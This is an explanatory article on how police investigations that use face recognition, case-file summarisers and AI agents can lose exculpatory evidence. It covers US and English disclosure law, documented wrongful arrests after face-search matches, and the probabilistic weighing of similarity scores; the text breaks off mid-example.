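# Designing AI-Assisted Investigations So That Exculpatory Evidence Stays Visible

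## What exculpatory evidence is and where an investigation loses it

Exculpatory evidence is evidence that tends to show a suspect did not commit the crime, or that weakens the case against them. Examples include a time-stamped receipt from a shop forty miles away and a witness's description of a much shorter man. Such evidence is usually mixed in with the other material an investigation collects, such as statements, camera footage, phone records, laboratory reports and notebook entries. It helps the suspect only if somebody gathers it, notices it, gives it fair weight and passes it on.

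Police in the United States and the United Kingdom now hand part of that work to artificial intelligence. Software suggests names from a photograph, searches and summarises case files, and proposes next steps. In known wrongful arrests that began with a face recognition match, evidence of innocence often existed but made no difference. This failure is older than the software, and some of the clearest examples come from cases that involved no AI.

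### What counts as exculpatory

In September 1984 a man shot Dolores Dye in a supermarket parking lot in New Orleans and drove off in her car. Two days later an informant nicknamed Beanie, who had the car, told police he had bought it from Curtis Kyles. Before trial the prosecution assured Kyles's lawyers that it had "no exculpatory evidence of any nature". A jury convicted Kyles, and he was sentenced to death. In *Kyles v. Whitley* (1995), the U.S. Supreme Court described the evidence the state had withheld and gave him a new trial.

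One item was the first account given by Henry Williams, whom the prosecution rated its best eyewitness. He described a man of medium build, about 5'4" or 5'5" and 140 to 150 pounds. Kyles was thin and about six feet tall, while Beanie was 5'5" and weighed 159 pounds. The description was plainly exculpatory because it pointed to a different man.

Another eyewitness, Isaac Smallwood, told the jury that he saw Kyles fire the shot. On the day of the murder, he had told police that he heard a pop, looked around, and saw the gunman only after the man was in the car. The earlier account undermines Smallwood's credibility, though it does not place Kyles anywhere else. Lawyers call this impeachment evidence, and it meets the second half of the definition because discrediting a witness weakens a case that relies on him. In *Smith v. Cain* (2012), the U.S. Supreme Court ordered a new murder trial because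 the state had not disclosed that its eyewitness said, shortly after the killings, that he could not identify any of the perpetrators. American disclosure law treats impeachment evidence like other exculpatory evidence, but the value of impeachment evidence depends on how much the case needs the witness, which can change from week to week.

Mitigating evidence bears on how severely a court should punish someone, not on whether they are guilty. The American disclosure rule takes its name from a case about such evidence, *Brady v. Maryland* (1963). John Brady did not dispute his guilt. He admitted taking part in a robbery that ended in murder, but said that his companion, Boblit, did the killing. Prosecutors withheld a statement in which Boblit admitted it. Maryland's highest court ordered a new trial on punishment only, because it thought the statement could not reduce Brady's offence below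 first-degree murder, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld that limit.

The absence of fingerprints on a window is a finding only if somebody dusted it properly, and even then it may or may not help the suspect. In England and Wales, the Ministry of Justice's *Criminal Procedure and Investigations Act 1996 (section 23(1)) Code of Practice* (2020) requires officers to record relevant negative information, and gives the example of people at a scene who say they saw nothing unusual.

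When it is unclear whether an item of evidence is exculpatory, a useful test is whether it would be more probable if the suspect were innocent than if they were guilty. If so, it is exculpatory, and the ratio of the two probabilities gives its strength. In an invented example, someone breaks into a flat above a chemist's shop at an unknown time between 8 p.m. and midnight, and police suspect Owen Tagg, who lives nearby.

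Tagg can prove that he sat in a restaurant across town from 8 until 9.30. This partial alibi is evidence of his innocence, even though it leaves two and a half hours of the four-hour window uncovered. Suppose the break-in was equally likely at any moment in that window. An innocent Tagg could have been at the restaurant whatever the time of the burglary. A guilty Tagg could have been there only if the burglary happened after 9.30, and the probability of that is 2.5/4, or 62.5%. The alibi therefore multiplies the odds of guilt by 0.625. A detective who had put the probability of guilt at 50% should now put it at about 38%.

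Next, officers run a fingerprint from the window frame through a database and get no match. If the database does not hold Tagg's prints, the blank result has no bearing on him. If it does, the weight of the result depends on the search's recall, the share of relevant items it finds. If the search would catch a true match nine times in ten, a blank result is about ten times as probable if the print is not Tagg's. Whether the burglar left the print is a separate question. The Kyles file contained a similar failed search. Police thought the killer might have left his own car at the supermarket, so they listed the licence plates still in the lots that evening. Kyles's was not among them. Louisiana objected that he could have moved his car earlier and that the list might be incomplete. The U.S. Supreme Court replied that this "confuses the weight of the evidence with its favorable tendency". It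 ranked the list below the other withheld items but still counted it in Kyles's favor.

A weak match to a second person is harder to recognise as exculpatory. Suppose a partial shoe print in the flat fits Tagg's trainers and also those of a man two streets away. The print is almost no evidence against the other man, but if one person committed the burglary, anything that raises the chance it was someone else lowers the chance it was Tagg, and the print does less to single him out. This reasoning fails if two burglars worked together. The Ministry of Justice's Code requires police to keep material on other suspects, but omits this category from its list of material that officers should presume likely to meet the disclosure test.

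An item can become exculpatory, or stop being so, as a case develops. The U.S. Supreme Court observed in *Kyles* that whether an item is favourable often depends on the rest of the record. A bus ticket may seem irrelevant until the suspect says he took the bus. The English Code therefore requires officers to review the retained material again once the defence has set out its case.

### The legal duties

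Disclosure is the prosecution's duty to give the defence material that helps the defence or weakens the prosecution case. In the United States, the duty comes from the Constitution. Under the 1963 *Brady* ruling, the prosecution denies a defendant due process if it suppresses favourable evidence that is "material either to guilt or to punishment", whether or not it acted in good faith. The ruling covered only evidence the defence had requested, but later decisions removed that condition.

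The duty to disclose then depends on whether the evidence is "material". Since *United States v. Bagley* (1985), evidence is material if there is a reasonable probability that its disclosure would have changed the result. In *Kyles* the U.S. Supreme Court held that a defendant must show that the suppression undermines confidence in the verdict. He need not prove that he would probably have been acquitted, or that too little evidence would have remained to convict him. Judges must weigh all the withheld items together. The Court also made prosecutors responsible for favourable evidence that only the police knew about.

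The test's weakness is that it is designed to be applied after a verdict, but a prosecutor has to apply it before there is one. Louisiana raised this objection, and the Court answered that a careful prosecutor will disclose when in doubt. But careful people can still differ widely about what is material. Every court that had previously heard Kyles's claim rejected it, and the Supreme Court itself split five to four.

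In England and Wales, the duty begins earlier, with the investigation. Section 23 of the *Criminal Procedure and Investigations Act 1996* calls for a code designed to ensure that investigators pursue all reasonable lines of inquiry. The resulting Ministry of Justice Code adds "whether these point towards or away from the suspect". The Crown Prosecution Service's *Disclosure Manual* notes that the duty may extend to material held by third parties. But the investigator decides what is reasonable, with a prosecutor's help if required, and need not make speculative enquiries of people who might conceivably hold relevant material.

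Under section 3 of the Act, the prosecutor must disclose material that "might reasonably be considered capable of undermining" the prosecution case, or of assisting the accused. This standard is easier to meet than *Brady*'s because nobody has to predict a verdict. But *Disclosure in the Digital Age* (2025), from the Independent Review of Disclosure and Fraud Offences, found that some officers were unsure whether the test was objective or a matter of their own opinion. Section 3 also covers only material that the prosecutor holds or has inspected. For the rest, prosecutors depend on a police disclosure officer, who lists the relevant material that the prosecution does not plan to use. The prosecutor may never open a witness statement listed only as "statement, 2 pages".

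### Five points of loss

Tagg is innocent. There are five stages at which an investigation may lose the evidence that could show this, and the loss looks different at each.

Investigators never gather some exculpatory evidence. Tagg tells the detective that he left the restaurant, caught a bus and spent the rest of the evening at his sister's. The bus has a camera, but nobody asks the operator for the recordings, which it wipes after ten days.

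Some exculpatory evidence is in the file, but nobody finds it. A neighbour told a constable on her doorstep that the man she saw leaving the yard had a bad limp. Tagg, the suspect, has no limp. The constable wrote down what she said, but the file now runs to 900 pages, and the detective searches it for "Tagg". The neighbour never knew that name, so the search misses her statement.

The restaurant receipt the detective does find, and discounts. It leaves time for a burglary, he reasons, and perhaps a friend paid the bill.

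He then applies for a warrant to search Tagg's home. In the application, he includes the face recognition search that suggested Tagg, Tagg's nearby address and his old conviction for theft, but leaves out the receipt and the neighbour's account.

Finally, evidence can be lost after the charge because nobody discloses it. Tagg's fingerprints are in the database, so it helps him that a search on the window print found no match. The report of that search stays in a laboratory folder, and his lawyer never learns of it.

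*Brady* mainly covers evidence the state already has, and does little to protect evidence that investigators never collected or preserved. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Arizona v. Youngblood* (1988), Tucson police had failed to refrigerate the clothing of a boy who had been abducted and assaulted, and had not tested it in time. Experts testified that prompt tests on properly kept samples might have cleared Larry Youngblood. The Court upheld his conviction, holding that police have no constitutional duty to perform any particular test, and that losing potentially useful evidence violates due process only if the defendant can show bad faith. DNA testing cleared Youngblood in 2000.

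English law does cover the bus recording, at least on paper. Tagg named the bus himself, so the police have a reason to think the operator holds something relevant, and they can ask for the footage by email. The sanction for not asking is weak. According to the CPS, when prosecutors decide whether the evidence supports a charge, they must take account of a failure to pursue a line of inquiry they advised. That applies only if a prosecutor heard about the bus in time to advise asking for the footage.

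Both systems cover the neighbour's account of a limping man. The police know about the constable's note, so under *Kyles* the prosecutor is responsible for it, and under the English Code it belongs on the disclosure officer's list. The obstacle is the volume of material. The largest case held by the Serious Fraud Office, which handles complex fraud, has 48 million documents, according to the Independent Review of Disclosure and Fraud Offences. At one document a minute, an officer working 37 hours a week for 47 weeks a year would need about 460 years to read them.

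No rule stops a detective from finding a receipt unconvincing, and confirmation bias, the inclination to seek and read evidence in ways that favour a theory already held, makes it easy to do so. The law can only keep the receipt available to others after he has discounted it. The distinction between weight and tendency helps, as does the Code's requirement to keep and list relevant material whatever the officer thinks it proves.

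*Brady* and section 3 protect people facing trial, so neither covers the warrant application. Under *Franks v. Delaware* (1978), an American defendant can challenge a warrant obtained through deliberate or reckless falsehood, and lower federal courts have extended this to omissions. In England and Wales, the Criminal Procedure Rules require an officer seeking a search warrant to disclose anything that might undermine the grounds for it. In both countries the judge generally hears from only one side, so an omission is hard to spot when the judge is deciding whether to issue the warrant. Someone arrested on such a warrant and released a week later may never reach the stage at which disclosure begins.

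### Three kinds of AI tool

Face search starts from a picture of an unknown person, such as a frame from the camera opposite the chemist's. The software converts the face into a string of numbers, compares it with the strings for a gallery of known faces (custody photographs, driving licences, images collected from the web) and gives each comparison a similarity score. The score measures how similar the two images are according to the software, not the probability that they show the same person. The software then returns a candidate list of similar faces, ranked by score. Unless the operator sets a minimum score, the list will have a top entry even when the burglar is not in the gallery. At most the result is a lead, meaning information that justifies further inquiry but does not establish who committed the crime. The other faces on the list can be exculpatory evidence, and so can an earlier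 search that did not return the suspect.

Case-file platforms take in material that police already hold, such as statements, phone downloads, interview recordings and camera footage. They turn speech into text and let an officer search the whole collection by keyword or by meaning. Many add a language model, which can answer questions about the file or write a summary or a timeline. A search by meaning might well have found the neighbour's mention of the limping man, but a two-page summary might equally have left it out, and an officer who read only the summary would have no way to know. Such omissions will matter more in England and Wales, where the Home Office's *Modernising the Criminal Disclosure Regime* (2026) commits the government to a revised Code that will not expect officers to review every item by hand.

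An AI agent is a system that takes a series of steps with tools, such as searches and database queries, and chooses each step itself. An agent asked who burgled the flat might run the face search, look up Tagg's record, pull his phone data and recommend a warrant. The officer did not choose those queries and may see only the recommendation. Software can therefore cause evidence to be lost at the first point of loss. If the agent settles on Tagg at its second step, it may never query the bus operator, and unless somebody logs its steps, the file will not show the omission.

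## Wrongful arrests after face recognition matches

Lawsuits and news investigations have documented, almost step by step, several wrongful arrests that began with a face search. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), whose lawyers represent some of the people arrested, keeps a running count. A June 2026 press release, *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest*, put the count at 15 people in the United States. In 2024 the ACLU knew of at least seven. The count leaves out British cases, of which at least two are public.

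Prosecutors dropped most of these cases before trial, so courts have seldom made findings about what went wrong. The arrests, the time in jail and the dropped charges are mostly undisputed. Claims about what an officer knew, and when, usually come from the arrested person's lawsuit, and the police account is often a sentence or two from a spokesman.

### Kimberlee Williams

In December 2019 and January 2020, someone posed as account holders at bank branches in three Maryland counties and withdrew thousands of dollars. According to Yu and Wessler, who work for the ACLU, a bank investigator sent a still from the security footage to Crimedex, an email list of police and private investigators. Somebody on the list ran the still through face recognition software and replied with the name and photograph of Kimberlee Williams, who lived in Oklahoma.

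In a memo to Montgomery County police, the bank investigator wrote that "facial recognition software" had flagged Williams, but did not explain who had run the search or how. The investigator told police in the other two counties that the suspect was "recognized" as Williams, a suspect in the Montgomery County case. One search by an unknown person had now led to three investigations. In two of them, police could not tell from the bank's message that software had made the identification, so the Montgomery County case would have looked like separate evidence against Williams.

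The ACLU of Maryland alleges that the Montgomery County detective then hid the search from the court. In his application for an arrest warrant, he wrote that Williams had been "identified" and that he had confirmed the identification by comparing photographs. The origin of the match was exculpatory, because a case that rests on one untraceable search is much weaker than one that rests on an identification by somebody who knows the suspect.

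Other evidence was easy to get. Williams had spent that period in Oklahoma with her family, celebrating Christmas and a daughter's birthday, and her social media posts carried Oklahoma location tags. One of the frauds involved a cheque made out to a name unconnected to the account holders. Nobody looked into the name or checked whether Williams could have been in Maryland.

On 23 June 2021 she was with a daughter who was delivering food to a military base in Lawton, Oklahoma, when a routine identity check at the gate turned up the warrants. She spent 23 days in an Oklahoma jail and more than three months in jail in Montgomery County. Prosecutors there dropped their charges in October, but charges in the other two counties were still open, so she spent two more months in jail in Prince George's County. Prosecutors dropped the last charges in December, about six months after her arrest. In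 April 2026 the ACLU wrote to the three police departments to ask for an investigation and an apology. The ACLU's accounts don't mention a reply.

### Robert Dillon

Shortly before midnight on 2 November 2023, a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, asked a girl under twelve whether she wanted to leave with him. The manager told police that the man was a regular customer. Almost ten months later, a deputy arrested Robert Dillon, a commercial crabber who lived more than 300 miles away in Fort Myers. Most of the public information comes from Dillon's side, in the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026). These are allegations, but his lawyers quote the investigator's notes and the warrant application.

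The picture that led to Dillon was poor. An officer had used his phone to photograph security footage on a computer screen, and the suspect's face was partly in shadow and turned from the camera. Dillon's lawyers believe that a sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office searched with these photographs. The investigator recorded the result as "a 93% match on facial features". That number is a similarity score, and it would have been weaker evidence against Dillon if ten other people had scored 92%. The lawyers allege that the sergeant did not pass on the number of candidates or their scores.

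The investigator phoned Dillon the same afternoon. Dillon recalls saying that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and that he had a scar from his hairline to his nose. He says the investigator replied, "I'm convinced it's you." According to the complaint, the investigator never noted the call in the case file.

In January 2024 the investigator requested licence-plate reader records for Dillon's two vehicles, covering the day of the incident and the days before and after. No reader in Duval County, which includes Jacksonville Beach, had recorded either vehicle. Like the list of licence plates in the Kyles case, this result favours the suspect, though how much depends on how many readers the county had and whether Dillon would have driven his own car.

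In the same week, the restaurant manager picked Dillon out of six photographs and wrote that she was "100%" sure. Software had already chosen him because he resembled the suspect, so her choice was weaker evidence than it seemed. She had also told police earlier that the suspect was a regular whom she had seen several times. A regular was almost certainly not Dillon, a crabber from the other end of the state, and if she was mistaken about having seen the man before, her memory of his face was less reliable too.

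The file then had no entries for six months. On 31 July 2024 the investigator applied for a warrant, citing the 93% match and the manager's choice. He left out the blank plate search, the phone call, Dillon's address and the manager's remark about a regular customer. A judge signed the warrant the next day. Dillon spent a night in jail and pledged the title to his truck to get out. Prosecutors dropped the charge on 24 October, 59 days after the arrest.

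The suspect collected his food without ordering at the counter, so Dillon's lawyers think he had ordered through an app. The order record may have been the most useful evidence, since it would normally include a phone number, an email address or a payment card. The lawyers believe police never asked McDonald's for it.

Jacksonville Beach police have said only that the State Attorney's Office decides whether a warrant goes ahead. The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, which runs Florida's shared face recognition system, was a defendant in the original suit. It told ABC News (*Man sues law enforcement*, 2026) that search results "are never 'matches'", that its training is clear on this, and that the Jacksonville Beach officer was wrong to base probable cause on a search result.

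### Angela Lipps

In April and May 2025 a woman with false identification took money from several banks around Fargo, North Dakota. On 14 July, US marshals arrested Angela Lipps in Tennessee. Her lawyer, Jay Greenwood, later found bank records of purchases she had made in Tennessee at the time of the frauds, and prosecutors dismissed the charges.

Reports disagree about how long Lipps was in jail. The most common figure is six months, as in the title of TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026). *Innocent grandmother spends more than 5 months in jail for AI error* (Gall, 2026) is closer to the Fargo police department's timeline, which *Woman files $10 million lawsuit against City of Fargo and Police detective* (Coen, 2026) printed in full. According to the timeline, she was arrested on 14 July, booked into the Cass County jail in North Dakota on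 30 October and released on 23 December. That is 162 days, including 108 in Tennessee. Her lawsuit says she was released a day later, on Christmas Eve.

It is harder to say how much of this time was due to the match. Fargo's assistant police chief, quoted in FOX 9's *Tennessee grandmother jailed after AI facial recognition misidentifies her in fraud case*, said that Tennessee had arrested Lipps for a probation violation. Officials could not say whether the violation or the extradition had kept her there. According to ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026), her complaint also says she waited in Tennessee while the state resolved alleged probation violations from an unrelated matter. There is no such second explanation for her 54 days in North Dakota.

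According to the complaint, an investigator in the neighbouring West Fargo department searched with the photograph on the fraudster's fake identity card rather than the bank's footage, and the software returned a picture of Lipps from social media. If the card showed somebody other than the fraudster, even a perfect match would have led police to the wrong person. Carmenaty (2026), in *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, detective over wrongful arrest*, reported a further allegation that the Fargo detective did not disclose where the picture came from when he sought charges.

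Lipps also alleges that the detective knew she lived in Tennessee, had never been to North Dakota and had no unexplained money. She says that her build, facial features and tattoos differed from those of the woman in the footage, and that West Fargo police thought the result was too weak on its own to support charges. Greenwood told KFGO, a Fargo radio station, that the checking had more or less ended with looking at her Facebook page.

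The first interview with Lipps listed in the police timeline took place on 19 December, five and a half months after North Dakota charged her. Her lawyer had told prosecutors a week earlier that he had potentially exculpatory evidence. She was released four days after the interview. Records of ordinary bank transactions cleared her, and police could have looked for them before sending the case to prosecutors in June.

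In March 2026, Dave Zibolski, then Fargo's police chief, admitted "investigative errors" and, according to Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026), told reporters that the department should not have used the face recognition tool. He also defended the decision to charge Lipps, because a prosecutor and a judge had reviewed the case and found probable cause. Jacksonville Beach police had made a similar argument about Dillon. But a second review adds little if both reviewers see the same file and the officer has left something out of it. The city now denies all of Lipps's allegations and has asked the court to dismiss her suit.

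When Fargo police let her go, they said the new evidence had left it unclear whether she was involved. Zibolski said in March that police had arrested another person in connection with the frauds.

### Alvi Choudhury

In January 2026 police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, at his home in Southampton for a £3,000 burglary in Milton Keynes, 100 miles away. He had never been to Milton Keynes. Wilding and Booth, in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary*, reported that Thames Valley Police had run footage of the burglar through the national face search system, which returned Choudhury's custody photograph. Police had the photograph because officers in Portsmouth had arrested him in 2021, after somebody attacked him on a night out, and released him without charge.

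Choudhury offered the officers at the door evidence that he had been in work meetings in Southampton on the day of the burglary, but they took him into custody anyway and held him for nearly ten hours. He says the man in the footage looked about 18, with lighter skin, a bigger nose and no beard. He also says the officers who came to interview him could see immediately that he was the wrong man.

The force apologised for the distress but denied that the arrest was unlawful. Its spokesperson said that officers had made "their own visual assessment" that Choudhury matched the man on the footage, after the software had returned him as a match. The force also told Choudhury that biased software might explain why he was arrested. Even so, one of its officers decided against raising the case as a wider lesson, because the force was already reviewing face recognition at a strategic level.

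Police in England can generally arrest a burglary suspect on reasonable suspicion without a warrant, so there may be no warrant application that could leave out evidence. The last check before custody is how officers respond to what the suspect tells them at the door, and here they discounted the suspect's account.

### The other cases

Christopher Gatlin's case is the best documented of those remaining, because a body camera recorded the moment when the exculpatory evidence appeared. The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) describes it. In December 2020, two men beat a security guard, Michael Feldman, on a train platform outside St. Louis, leaving him with a brain injury. Eight months later, a detective ran a mugshot search on a blurry still of an attacker whose face was half hidden by a hood and a surgical mask. Officers took a lineup to Feldman, who said he remembered very little.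 He first put Gatlin's photograph on the discard pile and pointed to another man. A detective then told him to picture the men in those two photographs in a stocking cap, and Feldman chose Gatlin.

The police complaint stated only that Gatlin "has been identified". A police report did mention the video, but the prosecutor learned of it months after the arrest, when an officer brought it up under questioning. A judge watched it at a hearing in February 2024 and barred the identification from court. When asked at the hearing whether his method was a reliable way to identify a suspect, the lead detective said it was not. Prosecutors dropped the charges the next month. Gatlin had spent 16 months in jail, partly because he had cut off an ankle monitor while on release. St. Louis County police declined to discuss the case but said they train officers to find independent evidence.

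The table covers Gatlin and nine others. The points where it shows exculpatory evidence being lost are interpretations of the published accounts. In the cases that depend on a person's appearance, it is unclear from those accounts whether an officer saw the difference and dismissed it or never made the comparison.

| Arrest | Evidence available | Point of loss | Outcome and reply | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
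| Nijeer Parks, Woodbridge, New Jersey, February 2019 | DNA and fingerprints from the scene pointing to another man; an alibi miles away | Not gathered: police did not wait for the laboratory or check the alibi | Ten days in jail. Woodbridge paid $300,000 without admitting wrongdoing; police did not respond | The Washington Post; Yu and Wessler; ACLU |
| Michael Oliver, Detroit, July 2019 | Tattoos covering both arms | Discounted or never compared | Three days in jail; charges dropped | Yu and Wessler; ACLU |
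| Robert Williams, Detroit, January 2020 | Hundreds of other faces on the candidate list | Discounted: a state examiner picked him by his features | About 30 hours in custody. Detroit paid $300,000 and agreed to new rules | The Washington Post; ACLU |
| Christopher Gatlin, St. Louis, August 2021 | The victim's poor memory and first choice of another man | Discounted, left out of the complaint, disclosed late | 16 months in jail; charges dropped | The Washington Post |
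| Alonzo Sawyer, Maryland, March 2022 | Said he was at his sister-in-law's house | Not gathered: alibi unchecked | Charges dropped. The state's attorney said Sawyer was "wronged" | The Washington Post |
| Randal Quran Reid, arrested in Georgia for Louisiana police, November 2022 | Had never been to Louisiana | Not gathered: whereabouts unchecked | Charges dropped; he sued | Yu and Wessler; ACLU |
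| Porcha Woodruff, Detroit, February 2023 | Eight months pregnant | Discounted or never compared | Charges dropped; she sued | Yu and Wessler; ACLU |
| Jason Vernau, Miami, July 2024 | Bank record and time stamp of his own legitimate cheque | Not gathered | Three days in jail; charges dropped. Police opened an internal investigation | The Washington Post |
| Trevis Williams, New York, April 2025 | Eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the suspect | Discounted or never compared | – | Yu and Wessler |
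| Jalil Richardson, of North Carolina, for Jacksonville sheriff's officers | Lived in another state | Apparently not gathered | Nearly three months in jail; charges dropped May 2026 | ACLU |

Vernau's case differs from the rest because the software correctly identified the man in the clip. The bank had sent police the wrong clip, and it showed an ordinary customer.

The ACLU's list also includes Jason Killinger (Reno, 2023), Javier Lorenzano-Nunez (Phoenix, 2024) and Beau Burgess (Orlando, 2025), but with little detail beyond the place and date. In Britain, South Wales Police paid damages in January 2026 to a Black man they had wrongly arrested after a face recognition match and held for 13 hours.

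### How often each failure occurs

Yu and Wessler name four people whom police arrested for crimes far from home, apparently without asking whether they could have been there: Kimberlee Williams, Reid, Dillon and Lipps. Richardson is a probable fifth. Five of the 15 cases involved visible physical differences. The clearest are those of Oliver, Woodruff and Trevis Williams, while the evidence about Dillon's scar and Lipps's build and tattoos comes from their own lawsuits. Parks's case is the only one in which police went ahead without waiting for forensic results. Dillon and Lipps each fall into two of these groups, so the three failures cover nine people, including Richardson. Choudhury's case, which is not on the American list, involved distance and, by his account, a difference in appearance.

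Enough is public about 12 of the 15 cases to say roughly at what stage the exculpatory evidence went missing. In seven, police never gathered at least some of it. Most of that evidence would have taken little effort to get, such as a bank statement or a phone call to a relative. Disclosure by the prosecution, the stage that the law regulates most closely, clearly mattered only in Gatlin's case.

The most common feature of these cases is a witness or officer who agreed with the software's match. In more than half of the 15 cases, according to the ACLU, police showed a witness a photo lineup that included the person the search had returned, and the witness picked that person. In others, including Kimberlee Williams's, an officer compared the two photographs and thought they looked alike.

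### What the list cannot show

The 15 are the errors that somebody discovered and made public, which can take years. Police arrested Kimberlee Williams in June 2021, and her case became public in April 2026. Gatlin's took more than three years. The list also omits three public cases that would bring the total to 18. One is Vernau's, perhaps left out because the software was right about him. Another is that of a Minnesota man named Perryman, whose 2023 complaint, published by the ACLU of Minnesota (2023), names unidentified county employees responsible for face recognition searches. The third is that of Alain Vizcay Osorio, whose false-arrest suit a federal judge in Kentucky allowed to proceed in November 2026, as ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reported.

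Nobody knows how many more wrongful arrests there have been, and there are good reasons to think the known ones are unusual. For an error to surface, somebody usually had to find proof of innocence and know that face recognition was involved. Lipps had a lawyer who went through her bank records. Sawyer's wife drove 90 miles to confront the probation officer who had identified him, and the officer withdrew the identification. As of January 2025, only seven states had laws explicitly requiring police or prosecutors to reveal that they had used the technology, according to The Washington Post. A defendant who pleads guilty will probably never find out whether the match was wrong.

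In 2015, Jacksonville detectives ran a face recognition search using a poor photograph of a man who had sold fifty dollars' worth of crack cocaine. The software gave Willie Allen Lynch a low score, but an analyst sent officers his photograph and criminal record as the likely seller. Lynch maintained that the match was false. According to Dillon's lawyers, the courts denied him the material he needed to challenge the search. He is not among the 15, and public information does not establish whether he should be.

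An error rate also needs a denominator, and there isn't one for the United States. Clearview AI, which sells face recognition to police, has told potential investors that 3,100 departments use its tools, but most departments do not have to report their searches and few keep records. The Washington Post identified 75 departments that use the technology. Forty shared records of cases that led to arrests, and 23 of those gave enough detail to tell whether officers had looked for other evidence. Fifteen of the 23 had arrested at least one person without any independent evidence. Those 15 are nearly two-thirds of the departments that kept and released sufficiently detailed records, which may be better or worse than other departments. Because the figure counts departments, it does not show what share of arrests lacked independent evidence or how many of the people arrested were innocent.

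British police run about 25,000 face recognition searches a month against some 19 million custody photographs, but that figure does little to show how often matches lead to wrongful arrests. Dividing the one known wrongful arrest in January 2026 by 25,000 would give a misleading error rate, because the arrest is only the error that a journalist heard about and the 25,000 includes every search that led to no arrest. A more useful measure would be the share of arrests following a match in which police had the wrong person. To calculate it, forces would have to record how each arrest began and how each case ended.

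Home Office research found that, in tests at certain settings, the British software produced false positives for 5.5% of Black faces, 4.0% of Asian faces and 0.04% of white faces. These rates give good reason to expect that mistaken arrests will fall unevenly across racial groups, and most of the people on the American list are Black. But the number of wrongful arrests also depends on whose photographs are in the gallery, which images police search with and what officers do with the result.

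The list also cannot show whether face search has made wrongful arrests more common. Police credit the technology with solving many difficult cases. After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, federal investigators used it alongside phone location data and social media posts, and more than 1,200 convictions followed. Mistaken identification is also much older than the software. The National Registry of Exonerations, an academic database, has recorded 986 exonerations since 1989 that involved a mistaken witness, more than a quarter of its total. A fair comparison would need the outcomes of similar investigations with and without a face search.

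## Independent corroboration of an AI lead

When a witness picks the software's candidate out of a photo lineup, as happened in more than half of the known American cases, the identification is weaker corroboration than it seems. The software chose the candidate for resembling the person in the image, and police then asked the witness whether the candidate resembled that person.

Independent corroboration is support for a lead from a source that the lead did not influence. More exactly, in probability theory, two pieces of evidence are independent if learning one would not change the probability of the other for someone who already knew whether the suspect was guilty.

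The evidence about Owen Tagg's evening in the restaurant multiplied the odds of his guilt by 0.625. Mortera and Dawid (2008), in *Probability and evidence*, call that multiplier the likelihood ratio. It compares the probability of the evidence if the suspect is guilty with its probability if he is innocent, and both probabilities must take account of any earlier evidence. When a witness picks a suspect from a lineup after a face search, the probability assuming innocence is how often witnesses pick an innocent person whom software has already selected, perhaps out of millions, for looking like the offender.

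A facial recognition search makes witnesses more likely to pick an innocent suspect, because an innocent person usually reaches the top of a candidate list by looking like the offender. The search hardly affects how often witnesses pick a guilty suspect, because he is the offender and looks the same however police found him.

Fitzgerald (2026), in *When Facial Recognition Technology (FRT) Goes Wrong*, contrasts a facial recognition lead with a fingerprint lead. In 2004 the FBI wrongly matched a print from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an Oregon lawyer. The print belonged to Ouhnane Daoud. Fingerprints are unrelated to facial appearance, so there was no reason to expect Mayfield to look like Daoud. If a witness had seen the bomber and then picked Mayfield from a lineup, that would have been independent support for the match, though misleading in this case.

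Leads based on appearance caused the same trouble before face recognition. Thomas Haynesworth became a suspect when an assault victim thought she recognised him on the street. Four more victims then identified him in lineups, and all five were wrong. The later identifications were weaker corroboration than their number suggests, because a man who looks enough like the attacker to mislead one victim is quite likely to mislead the others.

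### What a similarity score measures

The corroboration a case needs depends on how strong the lead was. Officers cannot determine that strength from a similarity score, such as the "93% match" in the Robert Dillon case, though they may try.

Each vendor sets its own scale for match scores. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) covers four commercial algorithms whose scales differ so much that the researchers could not compare scores directly. Instead, they calculated the score above which each algorithm would wrongly accept one pair of strangers in a thousand, and repeated this for rates down to one in a million. Even at one in a million, each search of Britain's 19 million custody photographs would let about 19 photographs of the wrong people past the threshold.

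Forensic laboratories try to convert face-comparison scores into likelihood ratios. Geradts (2026), in *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison*, explains that a ratio of 1,000 should mean the score is 1,000 times as likely if the two images show the same person as if they show different people. To make this conversion, a laboratory needs scores from many pairs whose identities it knows, ideally with images as poor as those in the case. Geradts tested eight systems on 4,991 computer-generated people. On images degraded to look like security footage, using one conversion for everyone overstated the evidence against South Asian and Afro-Caribbean faces and understated it against European ones, with a roughly fivefold gap between the extremes. Tests on photographs of real people confirmed the direction of the bias, though its size varied with the images.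 Between 74% and 84% of lookalike pairs, which show different people, got a ratio above 1, which counts as evidence of identity, and 7% to 9% got a ratio above 100.

Investigators must multiply even a correct likelihood ratio by the starting odds to find how probable it is that a person is the offender. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the offender is in a database of a million people. Before the search, each person in it has a one in two million chance of being the offender. A ratio of 1,000 raises that to about one in 2,000.

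The top-ranked face may also belong to a stranger because the offender is missing from the database. In *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?*, Bhatta, Dhakal and colleagues (2025) argue that the score alone cannot reliably reveal when this has happened, and they propose checking where the candidate's other photographs rank. If the candidate is the person in the image, his other photographs should also rank near the top. If he is only a lookalike, they should rank lower, because the resemblance may come from the lighting, the beard or the expression in a single picture.

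In a face recognition trial with clear images of white women, the right person was in the gallery for half the searches. When a second photograph of the top candidate came second in the ranking, the right person was in the gallery about 85% of the time. A small neural network that used the ranks of three further photographs also worked on blurred and low-resolution images, but only with modern face recognition software. Police can use this check only if the candidate has several photographs on file and the tool shows where they ranked.

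### The example in odds

Suppose police first heard of Owen Tagg when they searched the database with the frame from the camera opposite the chemist's and the software ranked his photograph first. There is a 50% chance that the burglar is in the database, and if he is, the software ranks him first 90% of the time. The top candidate is therefore the burglar with probability 0.5 × 0.9, or 45%. There is a 50% chance that the burglar is not in the database and a 5% chance that he is but the software ranked him lower. The odds that Tagg is guilty are therefore 45 to 55, or about 0.82.

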